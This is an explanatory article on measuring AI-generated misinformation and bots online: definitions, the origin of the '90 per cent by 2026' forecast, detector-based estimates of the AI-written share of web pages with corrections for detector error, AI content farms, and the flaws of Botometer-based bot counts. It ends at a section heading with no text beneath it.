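# AI-generated misinformation and human-sounding bots on the open web: the size of the harm and how it is measured

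## What is being counted, and what would count as harm?

Generative AI models produce text, pictures, sound or video from a short instruction. Since about 2022 anyone with a web browser has been able to use them, and some people use them to make false news articles, faked recordings of politicians, and social media accounts that pass for ordinary citizens. Researchers, governments and platforms want to know how much of this material exists, who sees it, and whether it has any effect. Their answers differ widely, in good part because they count different things under the same name.

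### The terms

Misinformation, in the broad sense, is false or misleading information, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread knowing it to be false. Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, whose 2017 study for the Council of Europe shaped much of the field's vocabulary, used "misinformation" more narrowly, for falsehoods that people share without meaning harm. They also added the category "mal-information" for genuine information that someone shares in order to hurt, often by making private material public, according to the summary in First Draft's *Council of Europe Report*. They rejected the term "fake news" because politicians had begun using it for coverage they disliked. Intention is hard to judge from a post, so the broad sense of "misinformation" is safer for counting.

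AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that a generative model made wholly or partly, but studies differ on how much AI involvement counts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counts any text that a language model wrote or revised. The search-marketing firm Graphite, whose results appeared in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, called an article AI-generated only when its detection software judged half or less of the text to be human. An article that a person wrote and then polished with a chatbot could count under the first rule but not under the second. Experts also cannot always tell whether AI was involved in a particular item. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 articles in which the British charity Full Fact had raised the possibility of AI involvement.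 In 33, the fact-checkers were unequivocal that AI had played a part, and in another 13 they were almost certain. In the rest, they hedged more heavily or did not assess the question.

A deepfake is an AI-generated image, recording or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Some bodies also use the word for depictions of invented people, as Europol, the EU's police agency, does in *Facing reality?* (2022).

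Other terms describe who is posting. A bot is an account run by software, and an AI bot is a bot that posts text from a language model. An inauthentic account hides who runs it, whether a person or a program writes the posts. An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while concealing who is behind it.

These categories overlap only in part. If a local news site uses a language model to write up a council meeting and the write-up is accurate, the article is AI-generated but not false. An invented prophecy of the end of the world pasted beside a photograph of Albert Einstein, an example from *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), requires no AI, and many people will take it for a real quotation. Misinformation can also misrepresent real events. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026) described how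 demonstrations against corruption in Bulgaria circulated as demonstrations for leaving the EU. A troll who is paid to pose as a voter in another country and posts by hand runs an inauthentic account but is not a bot, and much of what he posts may be true. An account that openly posts automatic earthquake alerts is a bot but deceives nobody.

A figure for one category therefore cannot be used for another. The most tempting mistake is to treat "AI-generated" as if it meant "false", and there is some direct evidence on how the two are related. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) took monthly samples of newly published websites from 2022 to 2025 and tested whether months with more AI text also had more factual errors. They found no statistically significant link, although three quarters of the American adults they surveyed leaned towards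 believing in one. They had only about thirty monthly data points and could have missed a modest link, but their result does not support treating the share of text that is AI-generated as the share that is false.

### From production to outcome

Most fears about false content concern a chain of events. Someone produces an item, other people see it, and some of them come to believe it or grow surer of what they already half believed. A few act on the belief, for example by voting differently or refusing a vaccine. If enough people act, a collective outcome changes, such as the result of an election.

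Fewer people are affected at each step from seeing a false story to believing it to acting on it. As an invented example, suppose that a million people see a false story about a candidate, that 5 per cent of them think worse of the candidate because of it, and that 2 per cent of those change their vote. The story has then moved 1,000 votes, too few to change the result of most national elections but enough to decide a very close one. Real figures are fairly easy to get for exposure and very hard to get for changed votes, so the literature has much more on the former.

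The usual measure at the production end is prevalence, the share of a defined set of pages, posts or accounts that has a given property. Measuring it requires a clear denominator and a sample that represents it, and fact-checks don't readily provide either for misinformation as a whole. Confirmed or suspected AI claims made up 24 per cent of everything Full Fact published in the period that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied. The denominator there is fact-checks, which are not a random sample of claims. Fact-checkers pick claims that are spreading widely or could hurt someone, and they often drop inconclusive investigations. The 24 per cent therefore describes Full Fact's output, and the share of AI in British misinformation as a whole could be much higher or lower.

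Exposure is how many people saw an item, and how often. The raw numbers tend to sound enormous. The 112 items in the Full Fact collection drew tens of millions of views in the United Kingdom over fifteen months, which is on the order of one view per resident in a country of nearly 70 million people. You can't tell from a view count whether the views were spread evenly or came mostly from a small group of heavy users. Total exposure was larger, because the collection is only a selection of what circulated. But a view count means little unless it is compared with everything else the same people saw.

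Measuring effects on belief and behaviour takes a different kind of study, one that compares people who saw an item with similar people who did not. The effect is the difference that seeing the item makes. The most reliable way to form the two groups is to assign people to them at random. Without random assignment the comparison misleads, because people who come across a false story about a politician are more likely to have disliked that politician already. Studies of behaviour also need to record what people do, because what people say in a survey they will do is a poor guide.

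Collective outcomes, such as election results, are the hardest to measure because nobody can rerun an election without the false stories. Researchers have to compare outcomes across places or years, or scale up from effects on individuals. Scaling up assumes that the individual effects neither cancel out nor amplify each other.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues counted a claim as potentially harmful if it could cause, or contribute to, a specific and substantial consequence. Of their 112 items, 46 met this test and the other 66 had little or no such potential. In 17 cases the claim was only narrowly inaccurate, in 19 the topic was trivial, and in 24 the evidence suggested that too few people believed it. In the remaining few, the people who did believe the claim lacked either the means or the motive to act. The test is useful, but it assesses only the potential for harm, and nobody measured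 the actual effects of the 46 claims.

Some harms can occur without most of the steps in this chain. A fraudster with a cloned voice needs to convince only one person. A sexual deepfake harms the woman it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake. The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. It depends on the public knowing that fakes exist, so it could in principle grow without anyone believing a particular fake. A finding that false stories rarely change votes would not show that any of these harms is small.

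Researchers disagree most about how much false beliefs change behaviour. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues sort the past decade's work into three schools. The first, which formed after the 2016 elections, held that misinformation strongly influences opinion and action. The second held that it does little beyond misinforming people about the facts. The third expects particular kinds of falsehood to affect particular audiences, with few effects otherwise. An older debate about newspapers, film and radio went through the same stages, from "powerful effects" in the 1920s to "limited effects" in the 1940s and a more conditional view from the 1970s on.

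### Stocks, flows and detector errors

Two technical matters explain many of the apparent contradictions between published figures. One is the difference between stock and flow. The stock is everything online at a given moment, including old pages, while the flow is what people publish in a given period, such as a month. If a web starts with 100 million human-written pages and people add 10 million pages a year, 35 per cent of them AI-generated, then AI-generated pages make up about 3 per cent of the stock after one year and about 8 per cent after three, even though their share of the flow hasn't changed. After three years, a journalist could accurately report either 8 or 35 per cent for the same web.

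*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of English-language pages collected in July 2026, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT came out. Pew notes in its methodology that the second figure is limited because only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a machine-readable publication date, and those pages are not a random subset of the web.

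Counts of AI text can also be wrong because they depend on detectors, programs that use patterns of wording to estimate whether a model wrote a passage. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI items it flags, and its specificity is the share of human items it correctly leaves unflagged. Even when both are high, the count can be badly wrong, because its accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are AI-generated.

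Rare things are hard to count with an imperfect test. According to Axios, the detector that Graphite used missed 0.6 per cent of AI articles in Graphite's tests and wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of human ones. If 100 out of 10,000 articles were AI-generated, it would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 416 of the 9,900 human articles. Four out of five flags would be wrong, and anyone who reported the raw total would put the AI-generated share at 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If half of the articles were AI-generated, about 96 per cent of its flags would be correct. The difficulty of counting rare things matters even more for bots than for text.

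If the error rates are known, the count can be corrected by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share flagged, then dividing the result by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. In the first example, that brings 5 per cent back down to 1. But the rates are hard to measure. Graphite tested how much its detector missed using only articles it had generated itself with GPT-4o, and the detector might miss more of the articles produced with other models or instructions. Visokay and colleagues found that one detector, usable on English, caught only 15 per cent of AI text in a test set covering other languages. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure, since almost nothing published before ChatGPT can be AI-generated. Pew's detector flagged about 1 per cent of pages from that period, and nearly all of those flags must be errors.

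### How the worry grew

Covert persuasion online began before AI could write the posts. Before the 2016 American presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, paid staff to pose as Americans on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. They invented activists and local groups and argued on several sides of American disputes. The operation relied on people working shifts and writing in a foreign language. Its effect on voters is a separate question.

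The first capable text generators threatened to remove that cost. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. It held back the full version at first because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2's output rambled, and using the model took some technical skill.

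ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022, let people generate text with AI without special skill. Bestvater and colleagues report that by 2026 around half of American adults used chatbots and 24 per cent used them daily. After ChatGPT's release, the AI-generated share of the web was no longer negligible, but a very large estimate of that share was already circulating.

### The 90 per cent forecast

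In its 2022 report on deepfakes, Europol wrote that experts estimated that as much as 90 per cent of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026". Many others repeated the claim, some in a stronger form. Harrison's *Experts: 90% of Online Content Will Be AI-Generated by 2026* changed "may" to "will" in its headline. Axios later described the figure as Europol's own estimate. Truepic, a company that sells tools for authenticating images, gave the date as 2025.

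The only support for the sentence in Europol's report is a footnote to Nina Schick's 2020 book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, with no page number. Europol made no estimate of its own, and the report gives no calculation or survey to back the sentence.

Schick, a writer and consultant on technology and politics, did not present the number as her own finding either. She told Wiblin in April 2021 that it came from "some experts who I was talking to", called it "a really punchy stat", and said it referred to up to 90 per cent of *audiovisual* content by the end of the decade. In an article for the accountancy body ICAEW, she put it at 90 per cent of online *video* within five to seven years, and acknowledged that this might be ambitious. In another interview, *The hope and peril of synthetic content* (Schaefer, 2021), she expected it to become increasingly evident over five to seven years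 that all content was "wholly or partially" the work of AI. When Schaefer noted that an expert in Schick's book had said three to five years, Schick replied that experts disagreed about the timing.

Schick did not name the experts behind the figure when she quoted it in 2021. People in the business were making similar forecasts. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon* (Riparbelli, 2025), Victor Riparbelli, chief executive of the AI video company Synthesia, recalled predicting five years earlier that 95 per cent of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025, and conceded that the current share was hard to measure. He may or may not have been one of Schick's sources. A biography of Schick on the website of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA lists Synthesia and Truepic among the companies she advises, but does not show whether she advised them when she wrote the book. Either company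 would have had a commercial reason to favour the figure.

The most quoted statistic in the subject comes from remarks by unnamed people. The remarks were mostly about video and gave a later date, but Europol, a police agency, repeated the claim in one sentence without these qualifications. The claim is also too poorly defined to test. "Online content" could mean pages, files, hours of footage or views, and could cover everything online or only what is added over a given period. Europol's definition of synthetic media includes anything "generated or manipulated" with AI, which could be read to include a photograph that a phone has sharpened automatically.

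For text, the forecast for 2026 was wrong by a wide margin on any ordinary reading. Visokay and colleagues estimate, after correcting for detector error, that about 24 per cent of crawlable pages in August were AI-generated or AI-edited. There is much less evidence about video, the medium the forecast was originally about. In April 2026, Dolezal and colleagues were still calling for studies of other media on the scale of their own work on text.

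## How much of the web is written by AI?

Recent estimates range from 9 per cent of American newspaper articles to about half of all new articles in English, with Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24 per cent in between. They cover only text, not images or video. Few web pages disclose how they were written, so all the estimates depend on software that guesses from the wording whether AI wrote the text, and they can be no more accurate than that software.

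### How text detectors work

Most estimates come from classifiers. Developers train a neural network on texts that people wrote and texts that language models wrote or edited, until it can tell them apart. The network learns many small differences in word choice and sentence structure, most too slight for a reader to notice. The company Pangram Labs makes the classifiers used for most of the figures below. It sells access to its main detector and gives away a smaller one, Open Pangram, which scores a text from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI). Researchers choose the score at which a page counts as AI. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center chose 0.2 because at that setting the free detector's results were close to the paid one's.

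Other detectors need no labelled examples and instead rely on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's words are according to a language model. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, but so do famous speeches and legal boilerplate, and an AI text on an odd subject can score high. Binoculars, a free detector, therefore uses two related language models. It divides the text's perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predictions at each point are according to the other model. A low ratio means the text is about as predictable as words a model would have produced in the same place.

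How the two types of detector compare depends on the text. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram and Binoculars each caught about 72 per cent of the fully AI-generated English in RAID, a standard test collection. On texts that people had written together with a language model, Open Pangram caught 94 per cent and Binoculars caught 34 per cent. Dolezal and colleagues compared four detectors and found that Binoculars wrongly flagged 35 per cent of human texts of ten words or fewer as AI. When AI texts it had already caught were placed inside the code of a web page, it missed about a tenth of them. Pangram's paid detector made no mistakes on passages of more than 50 words, though the test used only 20 human and 20 AI texts for each range of lengths. Because detectors do badly on very short text, estimates for the web leave out most social media posts and comments.

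The best way to test a detector for false alarms is to run it on old pages. For *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff tuned two detectors to flag 1 per cent of Wikipedia articles written before GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the first ChatGPT. The same detectors then flagged over 5 per cent of newly created English articles, far more than false alarms at the old rate could explain.

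Visokay and colleagues ran a similar check on web pages collected from 2019 to 2021. They had set Open Pangram for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate on standard test texts, but it flagged 4.5 per cent of the old English pages and 28.5 per cent of those that mixed English with another language. To check whether these pages contained early AI text, they ran Pangram's newest paid detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. Error rates measured on standard test texts can therefore be several times too low for the open web.

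### Correcting for detector error

Let *p* be the true share of AI pages and *f* the share that the detector flags. The detector flags AI pages at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and human pages at a rate of 1 minus its specificity. The flagged share is therefore

*f* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms in *p* and solving gives

*p* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

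Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. If the detector's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the formula's denominator is zero. The detector then does no better than chance, so no correction can recover the true share.

In the tests for Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), Pangram's detector had a sensitivity of 98.6 per cent and a specificity of 98.2 per cent. Suppose 2,500 out of 10,000 pages are AI-generated. The detector correctly flags 2,465 of them and wrongly flags 135 human pages, so about 5 per cent of its flags are wrong. The flagged share is 26 per cent, and correcting for the detector's error rates brings it back to 25 per cent. If only 100 of the 10,000 pages are AI-generated, about 64 per cent of the flags are wrong, and the flagged share is 2.8 per cent, nearly three times the true share of 1 per cent.

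The correction works only if the error rates hold for the pages in question. Suppose again that the detector flags 26 per cent, but that its sensitivity on real web pages is 72 per cent, as Open Pangram's was on RAID. The true share is then 34 per cent. If instead the sensitivity is as first assumed but the false-alarm rate is 4.5 per cent, the true share is 23 per cent. An error in the false-alarm rate distorts the estimate more when AI text is rare. With a false-alarm rate of 4.5 per cent, a flagged share of 2.8 per cent gives an estimated true share of about minus 2 per cent, which is impossible and shows that something is wrong with the inputs.

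Sensitivity is the harder rate to check, because nobody has a large set of real web pages known to be AI-generated.

### A quarter of crawlable pages

The largest study, by Visokay and colleagues, applies a more elaborate version of this correction. It uses 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies a large part of the public web about once a month. The researchers drew about 20,000 sites from each snapshot, then took random pages from each site, which gave them 5.1 million pages with at least 500 characters of main text.

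A simple random sample of pages would have contained very few from the most prominent sites. The researchers therefore divided sites into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a site by how many others link to it and how important those sites are. They included all roughly 900 sites in the top tier, sampled from the other five, and weighted the results to match the whole crawl.

They then fitted a Bayesian model, which estimates the share of AI pages and the detectors' error rates together by finding combinations that would produce the flags the detectors gave. It divides pages into groups by language, length, tier and domain ending, such as .com or .gov. Each group has its own AI share, which can change over time, and its own false-alarm rate, which is estimated mostly from the snapshots taken before 2022. Sensitivity is estimated from collections of labelled text. Unlike the simple formula,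 the model includes the uncertainty about error rates in the final figure.

The model's estimate for August 2026 is that 23.6 per cent of pages contain AI-generated or AI-edited text (95 per cent interval 22.9 to 24.4). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 11.6 per cent in the top tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, and 27.5 per cent in the bottom tier. The two lowest tiers accounted for almost four fifths of the growth since 2021. They include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor, so much of the AI text on the web is probably routine copy for small businesses.

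The AI-written share was 29.5 per cent on .com sites and about 6 per cent on .gov and .edu sites. It was 32.8 per cent among pages only in English and 17 per cent among pages with no English. These gaps shrank only a little when the researchers compared pages of similar length and prominence.

The study has several weaknesses, most of which its authors acknowledge. The model assumes that Open Pangram and Binoculars make their mistakes independently. This holds almost exactly on old English pages, where both detectors flagged 5,278 pages and chance would have produced 5,422. On AI text, however, they tend to miss the same passages. The model therefore gives too much weight to a double miss as evidence of a human author, which biases the estimate downwards.

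Binoculars caught between 34 and 73 per cent of the AI text in English test collections, but in recent snapshots it flagged only 8 to 13 per cent of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. According to the model, Binoculars performs close to chance on real web pages. If so, the estimate of 24 per cent comes almost entirely from Open Pangram and the correction for its errors.

A bigger problem is that those errors may have changed since 2021. When a detector flags more pages every month, AI text may be spreading, or the detector may be flagging more human text, perhaps because people have started to write like chatbots. The flags alone are not enough to tell which is happening. Visokay and colleagues let the error rates change once, after 2021, and the estimate stayed between 22 and 24 per cent in every version of the model that allowed the AI share to change over time. In a trial on part of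 the data, they instead let the false-alarm rate drift from one snapshot to the next. The estimate at the end of the series then fell to between 9 and 22 per cent, depending on how much drift they allowed, and the data did not favour either version. The published interval, which is less than two percentage points wide, therefore greatly understates the uncertainty.

The figure for other languages is even less reliable. Open Pangram caught only 36 per cent of the AI text in a multilingual test collection, and that text came from models from around 2023. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages that none of the tests covered.

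### New articles, new sites and newspapers

Graphite estimated the AI-generated share of articles by publication date, rather than the share of everything online. It took 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, published between January 2020 and March 2026, ran three detectors on each, and averaged the results. For two of the detectors, Graphite counted an article as AI-generated if most of it appeared to be AI text. The third gives a single verdict per article, and Graphite counted both "AI" and "mixed" verdicts as AI-generated. The AI-generated share reached 36 per cent a year after ChatGPT's launch and 48 per cent after two years. It was 49.6 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, with little movement in between.

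Graphite is a marketing firm that advises companies on being found through search engines and chatbots, so it has a commercial interest in what its clients believe about AI writing. It suspects that growth in AI articles stopped because publishers noticed that these articles rarely show up in search results. The claim that they rarely show up rests on another of Graphite's own studies. The firm has released its data without the web addresses, so outsiders can't look at the articles.

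Correcting for detector errors barely changes the estimate of one half. With the error rates that Graphite measured for Pangram, a flagged share of 50 per cent becomes 49.8 per cent. But Graphite measured sensitivity on 6,000 articles it had generated from summaries with a single set of instructions, and it did not test AI-generated articles that a person had then edited. If the detectors miss many of those, the true share is above one half.

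Dolezal and colleagues found a lower figure for new material, 35 per cent by mid-2025. They sampled pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, took one page per site, and judged each page by its longest paragraph. A roofing contractor's site therefore counts as much as a newspaper's, so the sample leans towards small sites, where AI text is more common. But some pages were already years old when the Archive first saved them, which lowers the figure. The researchers did not correct for detector error.

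Newspaper articles are much less likely to be AI-generated than new web articles as a whole. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the Pangram detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It labelled 5.2 per cent as AI-generated and another 3.9 per cent as mixed. The combined share was 1.7 per cent at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. Weather reports had the highest rate of any topic, about 28 per cent, and reports on war and conflict had one of the lowest, about 4 per cent. One newspaper, the *Argonaut*, appeared to consist entirely of AI articles under the names of invented reporters. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only seven disclosed AI use.

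The researchers also ran Pangram on articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. It flagged 4.6 per cent of opinion pieces and 0.7 per cent of other articles. Most of the flagged pieces came from guest writers, including politicians and executives. Pangram flagged almost none of the regular columnists' pieces.

| Source | What it counts | AI share |
|---|---|---|
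| Visokay and colleagues | Crawlable pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English-only pages | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |
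| Russell and colleagues | American newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9% |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the gap between 24 and 50 per cent arises because Visokay and colleagues counted everything in the crawl, including pages from long before ChatGPT, while Graphite counted new articles. Pew's sample shows the same effect. The share rises from 10 to 35 per cent when Bestvater and colleagues keep only pages dated after ChatGPT's launch.

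Language and page type widen the gap. Graphite's sample is all English, and English pages contain more AI text than pages in other languages. It also includes only articles and list-style articles with a machine-readable label identifying them as articles. Publishers often add such labels to help search engines, so the sample may lean towards sites that write for search traffic and have the most to gain from cheap text. Different definitions of AI text narrow the gap, because Graphite usually required most of an article to be AI text, while Visokay and colleagues also counted human text that a model had revised. This probably matters little, as Pangram found AI-assisted passages in only 1.9 per cent of Graphite's articles.

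These differences can account for the levels, but the trends are harder to reconcile. Graphite's share has been flat since early 2025, when Visokay and colleagues find that growth sped up. The AI share of all existing pages can keep rising after the share of new pages levels off, because new pages still contain more AI text than old ones. But how fast it rises should depend on the gap between the two shares. During 2023 and 2024, AI text made up an average of about 9 per cent of existing English-only pages in Visokay and colleagues' data and roughly a third of new articles in Graphite's. Since then, the averages have been about 24 and 50 per cent. The gap was around 25 points in both periods, so one would expect similar growth, but growth in the AI share of English-only pages rose from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year.

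There are several possible explanations, and nobody has yet shown which is right. AI may have spread to product and company pages later than to articles. Site owners may be rewriting old pages with AI, which adds to the stock of AI-written pages without adding new articles. Or Open Pangram may have begun to flag more human text as AI. In the trial that allowed its false-alarm rate to drift, the late rise turned into a decline.

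Two estimates of the share of existing web pages with AI text differ widely, even though they used the same archive and the same free detector. Bestvater and colleagues found AI text on 10 per cent of English-language pages. Visokay and colleagues, using data from a month later, found it on 33 per cent, or about 28 per cent if pages that mix English with another language are included. Part of the reason is that Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with little text, which make up about two fifths of the archive. They also used a different cut-off score and corrected for errors. They calculate that if they had kept the short pages, the detector would have flagged 13 to 19 per cent of English pages. They write that this range "brackets" the 10 per cent that Bestvater and colleagues found, but 10 is below it, and the rest of the gap is unexplained so far.

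Agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because almost all of them rely on Pangram. The company gave free or subsidised access to Dolezal and colleagues and to Visokay and colleagues, and some of its staff co-wrote the newspaper study. The other two detectors in Graphite's study, from GPTZero and Copyleaks, provide some independent support because they showed a similar trend. Bestvater and colleagues also counted some habits of AI prose directly, on pages published after ChatGPT's launch. Between 2023 and 2026, the dash that chatbots favour became about twice as common, and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" became nearly three times as common. These counts don't depend on a detector and confirm that the web's prose has changed, but they can't be turned into a percentage of pages written by AI.

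A cautious estimate is that AI wrote or edited between a tenth and a third of the English-language pages online in mid-2026, and between a third and a half of recent ones. Estimates for other languages are too uncertain to support even a range that wide.

### How much AI text is false?

Russell and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They checked 100 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and in five of those labelled human. A hallucinated claim is fluent but false or unsupported, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic or date.

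That is a large difference, but both samples are small. AI articles also come more often from small papers, so less editing may explain part of it. Even if AI text is much less reliable than human text, it can account for a minority of the errors, because newspapers still publish far more human articles. In 10,000 articles with the mix that Russell and colleagues found, about 215 fully AI-generated articles and about 450 human ones would contain a hallucinated claim. The human figure is based on just five articles and could easily be half or twice as large.

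Dolezal and colleagues found no link between AI text and factual errors on new websites, but their design would have had trouble detecting one. A language model extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people recruited online searched for evidence for or against them. Each person handled five pages, so they checked at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight for each month of the study. The researchers compared months rather than individual pages, and did not report whether the AI pages in the sample contained more errors than the human ones. Their findings on style were clearer. AI pages were more alike in content than human pages, and about twice as positive in tone.

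The two results don't necessarily conflict. A news report contains names, quotations and figures that a model can get wrong, while a page advertising a roofing firm has few checkable claims. Neither study reports what share of the web's AI text is false.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counts AI content farms, which are websites that publish large amounts of AI-generated news with little human oversight, usually to earn advertising money and sometimes to spread propaganda. It found 49 of them in April 2023, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. It later counted 794 in 16 languages, many with bland names such as Ireland Top News, according to beSpacific's *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*. By March 2026 the count had reached 3,006, according to *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis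 and colleagues.

These numbers don't measure growth reliably, because NewsGuard changed how it searches. In 2023 its analysts looked for phrases that chatbots typically produce, which misses any site whose operator deleted them. NewsGuard (2026) now works with Pangram Labs, whose software flags sites with a lot of AI text before analysts review them. According to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*, the list was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month in March 2026. Even at 300 a month, it would have added 3,600 sites in a year, more than the whole list contained, so it can't have grown that fast for long. The switch to software would likely cause a sudden jump even if people weren't setting up new farms any faster.

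The list also doesn't show what share of the web these sites make up. The link data that Visokay and colleagues used covers roughly 90 million domains, so the 3,006 listed sites are a tiny fraction of the web, though each may publish hundreds of articles. NewsGuard describes their content as "often inaccurate", but a site can qualify without anyone having checked most of its articles, and the count doesn't measure how many people read them.

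## How many accounts are bots, and can the human-sounding ones be found?

Nobody outside the platforms can say how many social media accounts are bots, and the figures people quote range from a few hundredths of a per cent to more than half. Poor detection tools explain some of the difference. People also quote figures for bot traffic on the web as if they measured the number of bot accounts, and figures for bot accounts as if they measured how much of what people read comes from bots.

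### Traffic, accounts and posts

The largest figures are for traffic. Imperva, which sells protection against bots, reports in its *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) that just over 53 per cent of web traffic was automated in 2025, up from 51 per cent the year before. According to Chang's *The 2026 Bad Bot Report is Here!* (2026), Imperva classes 40 per cent as malicious, which appears to mean 40 per cent of all traffic rather than of automated traffic.

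Traffic here means requests to websites. Search engine crawlers, price-comparison services and programs that guess passwords all send huge numbers of requests without posting anything for people to read. The AI bot traffic in these figures also comes mostly from reading pages. Akamai (2025), a company that delivers and protects websites, found that AI bots made up nearly 1 per cent of the bot traffic on its network, and attributed the recent surge to scraping, the bulk copying of web pages. Imperva reported a bot share of 52 per cent in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, so the total can't be used to estimate how many language models are posting.

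Counts of accounts come closer, but they include accounts that nobody reads, however often they post.

The "dead internet" theory, which spread from obscure message boards to a wider public in 2021, holds that bots and automatically generated content have displaced most human activity online. The full version adds that governments or companies arranged this to manipulate the public. Imperva's traffic figures, which supporters often cite, don't show that bots have displaced people, because bots could send nine tenths of all requests while people still read only each other's posts. Showing that would require evidence that software writes most of what people read. The claim about manipulation would require evidence about who is behind it.

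Some people in the industry now take the milder version seriously. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2025 that a lot of Twitter accounts seemed to be run by language models. The link-sharing site Digg relaunched in January 2026 and closed two months later, blaming an "unprecedented bot problem" among other things. Neither case shows what share of accounts or posts is automated.

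### Bot detection before language models

Most academic counts of bots on Twitter, which became X in 2023, relied on Botometer, a free tool from Indiana University. Its developers gathered accounts that people had labelled as human or bot and used them to train a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees into a score from 0 to 1 for each account. The trees use more than 1,000 features, including the account's age, how often it posts, what kinds of words it uses and who retweets whom among the accounts around it. Researchers picked a cut-off score and counted every account above it as a bot.

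Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested the bot-detection tool Botometer on 4,134 accounts, including those of American and German politicians and of openly labelled bots. They weighted the sample so that 15 per cent of accounts were bots, to match an earlier estimate for Twitter. At a cut-off score of 0.76, used in a study of German politics, 41 per cent of the accounts flagged as bots belonged to people, and Botometer missed about 80 per cent of the bots.

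Those results imply a false-alarm rate of about 2.5 per cent. But bots, like AI text, are harder to count the rarer they are. If they made up 5 per cent of accounts, about seven in ten flags would be wrong. In one collection checked daily for three months, 27 per cent of the bots also scored above the cut-off on some days and below it on others.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, argued that the usual way of counting was circular. Let *x* stand for an account's features. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible calls the account a bot when

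*p*(bot) × *p*(*x* | bot) > (1 − *p*(bot)) × *p*(*x* | human),

where *p*(*x* | bot) is how common those features are among bots and *p*(bot) is the share of all accounts that are bots. But *p*(bot) is what the researchers want to find out. Choosing a cut-off amounts to assuming a value for it, so researchers who expect many bots can choose a low cut-off and find many.

Raw counts are unreliable for this reason. Researchers could in principle correct a count for known error rates, as with AI text on the web, but Botometer's errors were too large for that to work well. With the rates above, if the true false-alarm rate were one percentage point higher than assumed, a corrected estimate of 15 per cent should be about 10 per cent.

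Gallwitz and Kreil also checked who the supposed bots were. In April 2018 Botometer gave 47 per cent of the members of Congress on Twitter a bot-like score. A year later the figure was 0.4 per cent, possibly because the developers had added those accounts to the training data. The German study had estimated that 9.9 per cent of political parties' followers were bots in 2017. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated it in May 2019 with the same cut-off, they got 51.8 per cent. They inspected 109 of the 270,572 flagged accounts and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once. They also checked a sample of 121 accounts that a study of vaccine tweets had counted as bots, and found that 116 were people with no sign of automation and five were automated but harmless.

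They concluded that the best guess for the number of malicious bots following the German parties was zero, which goes too far. Finding no bots among 109 flagged accounts is compatible with up to about 3 per cent of all flagged accounts, or more than 7,000, being bots. They also did not check any of the accounts that Botometer had scored as human, and inspecting accounts by eye misses bots that look human.

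### Twitter's 5 per cent

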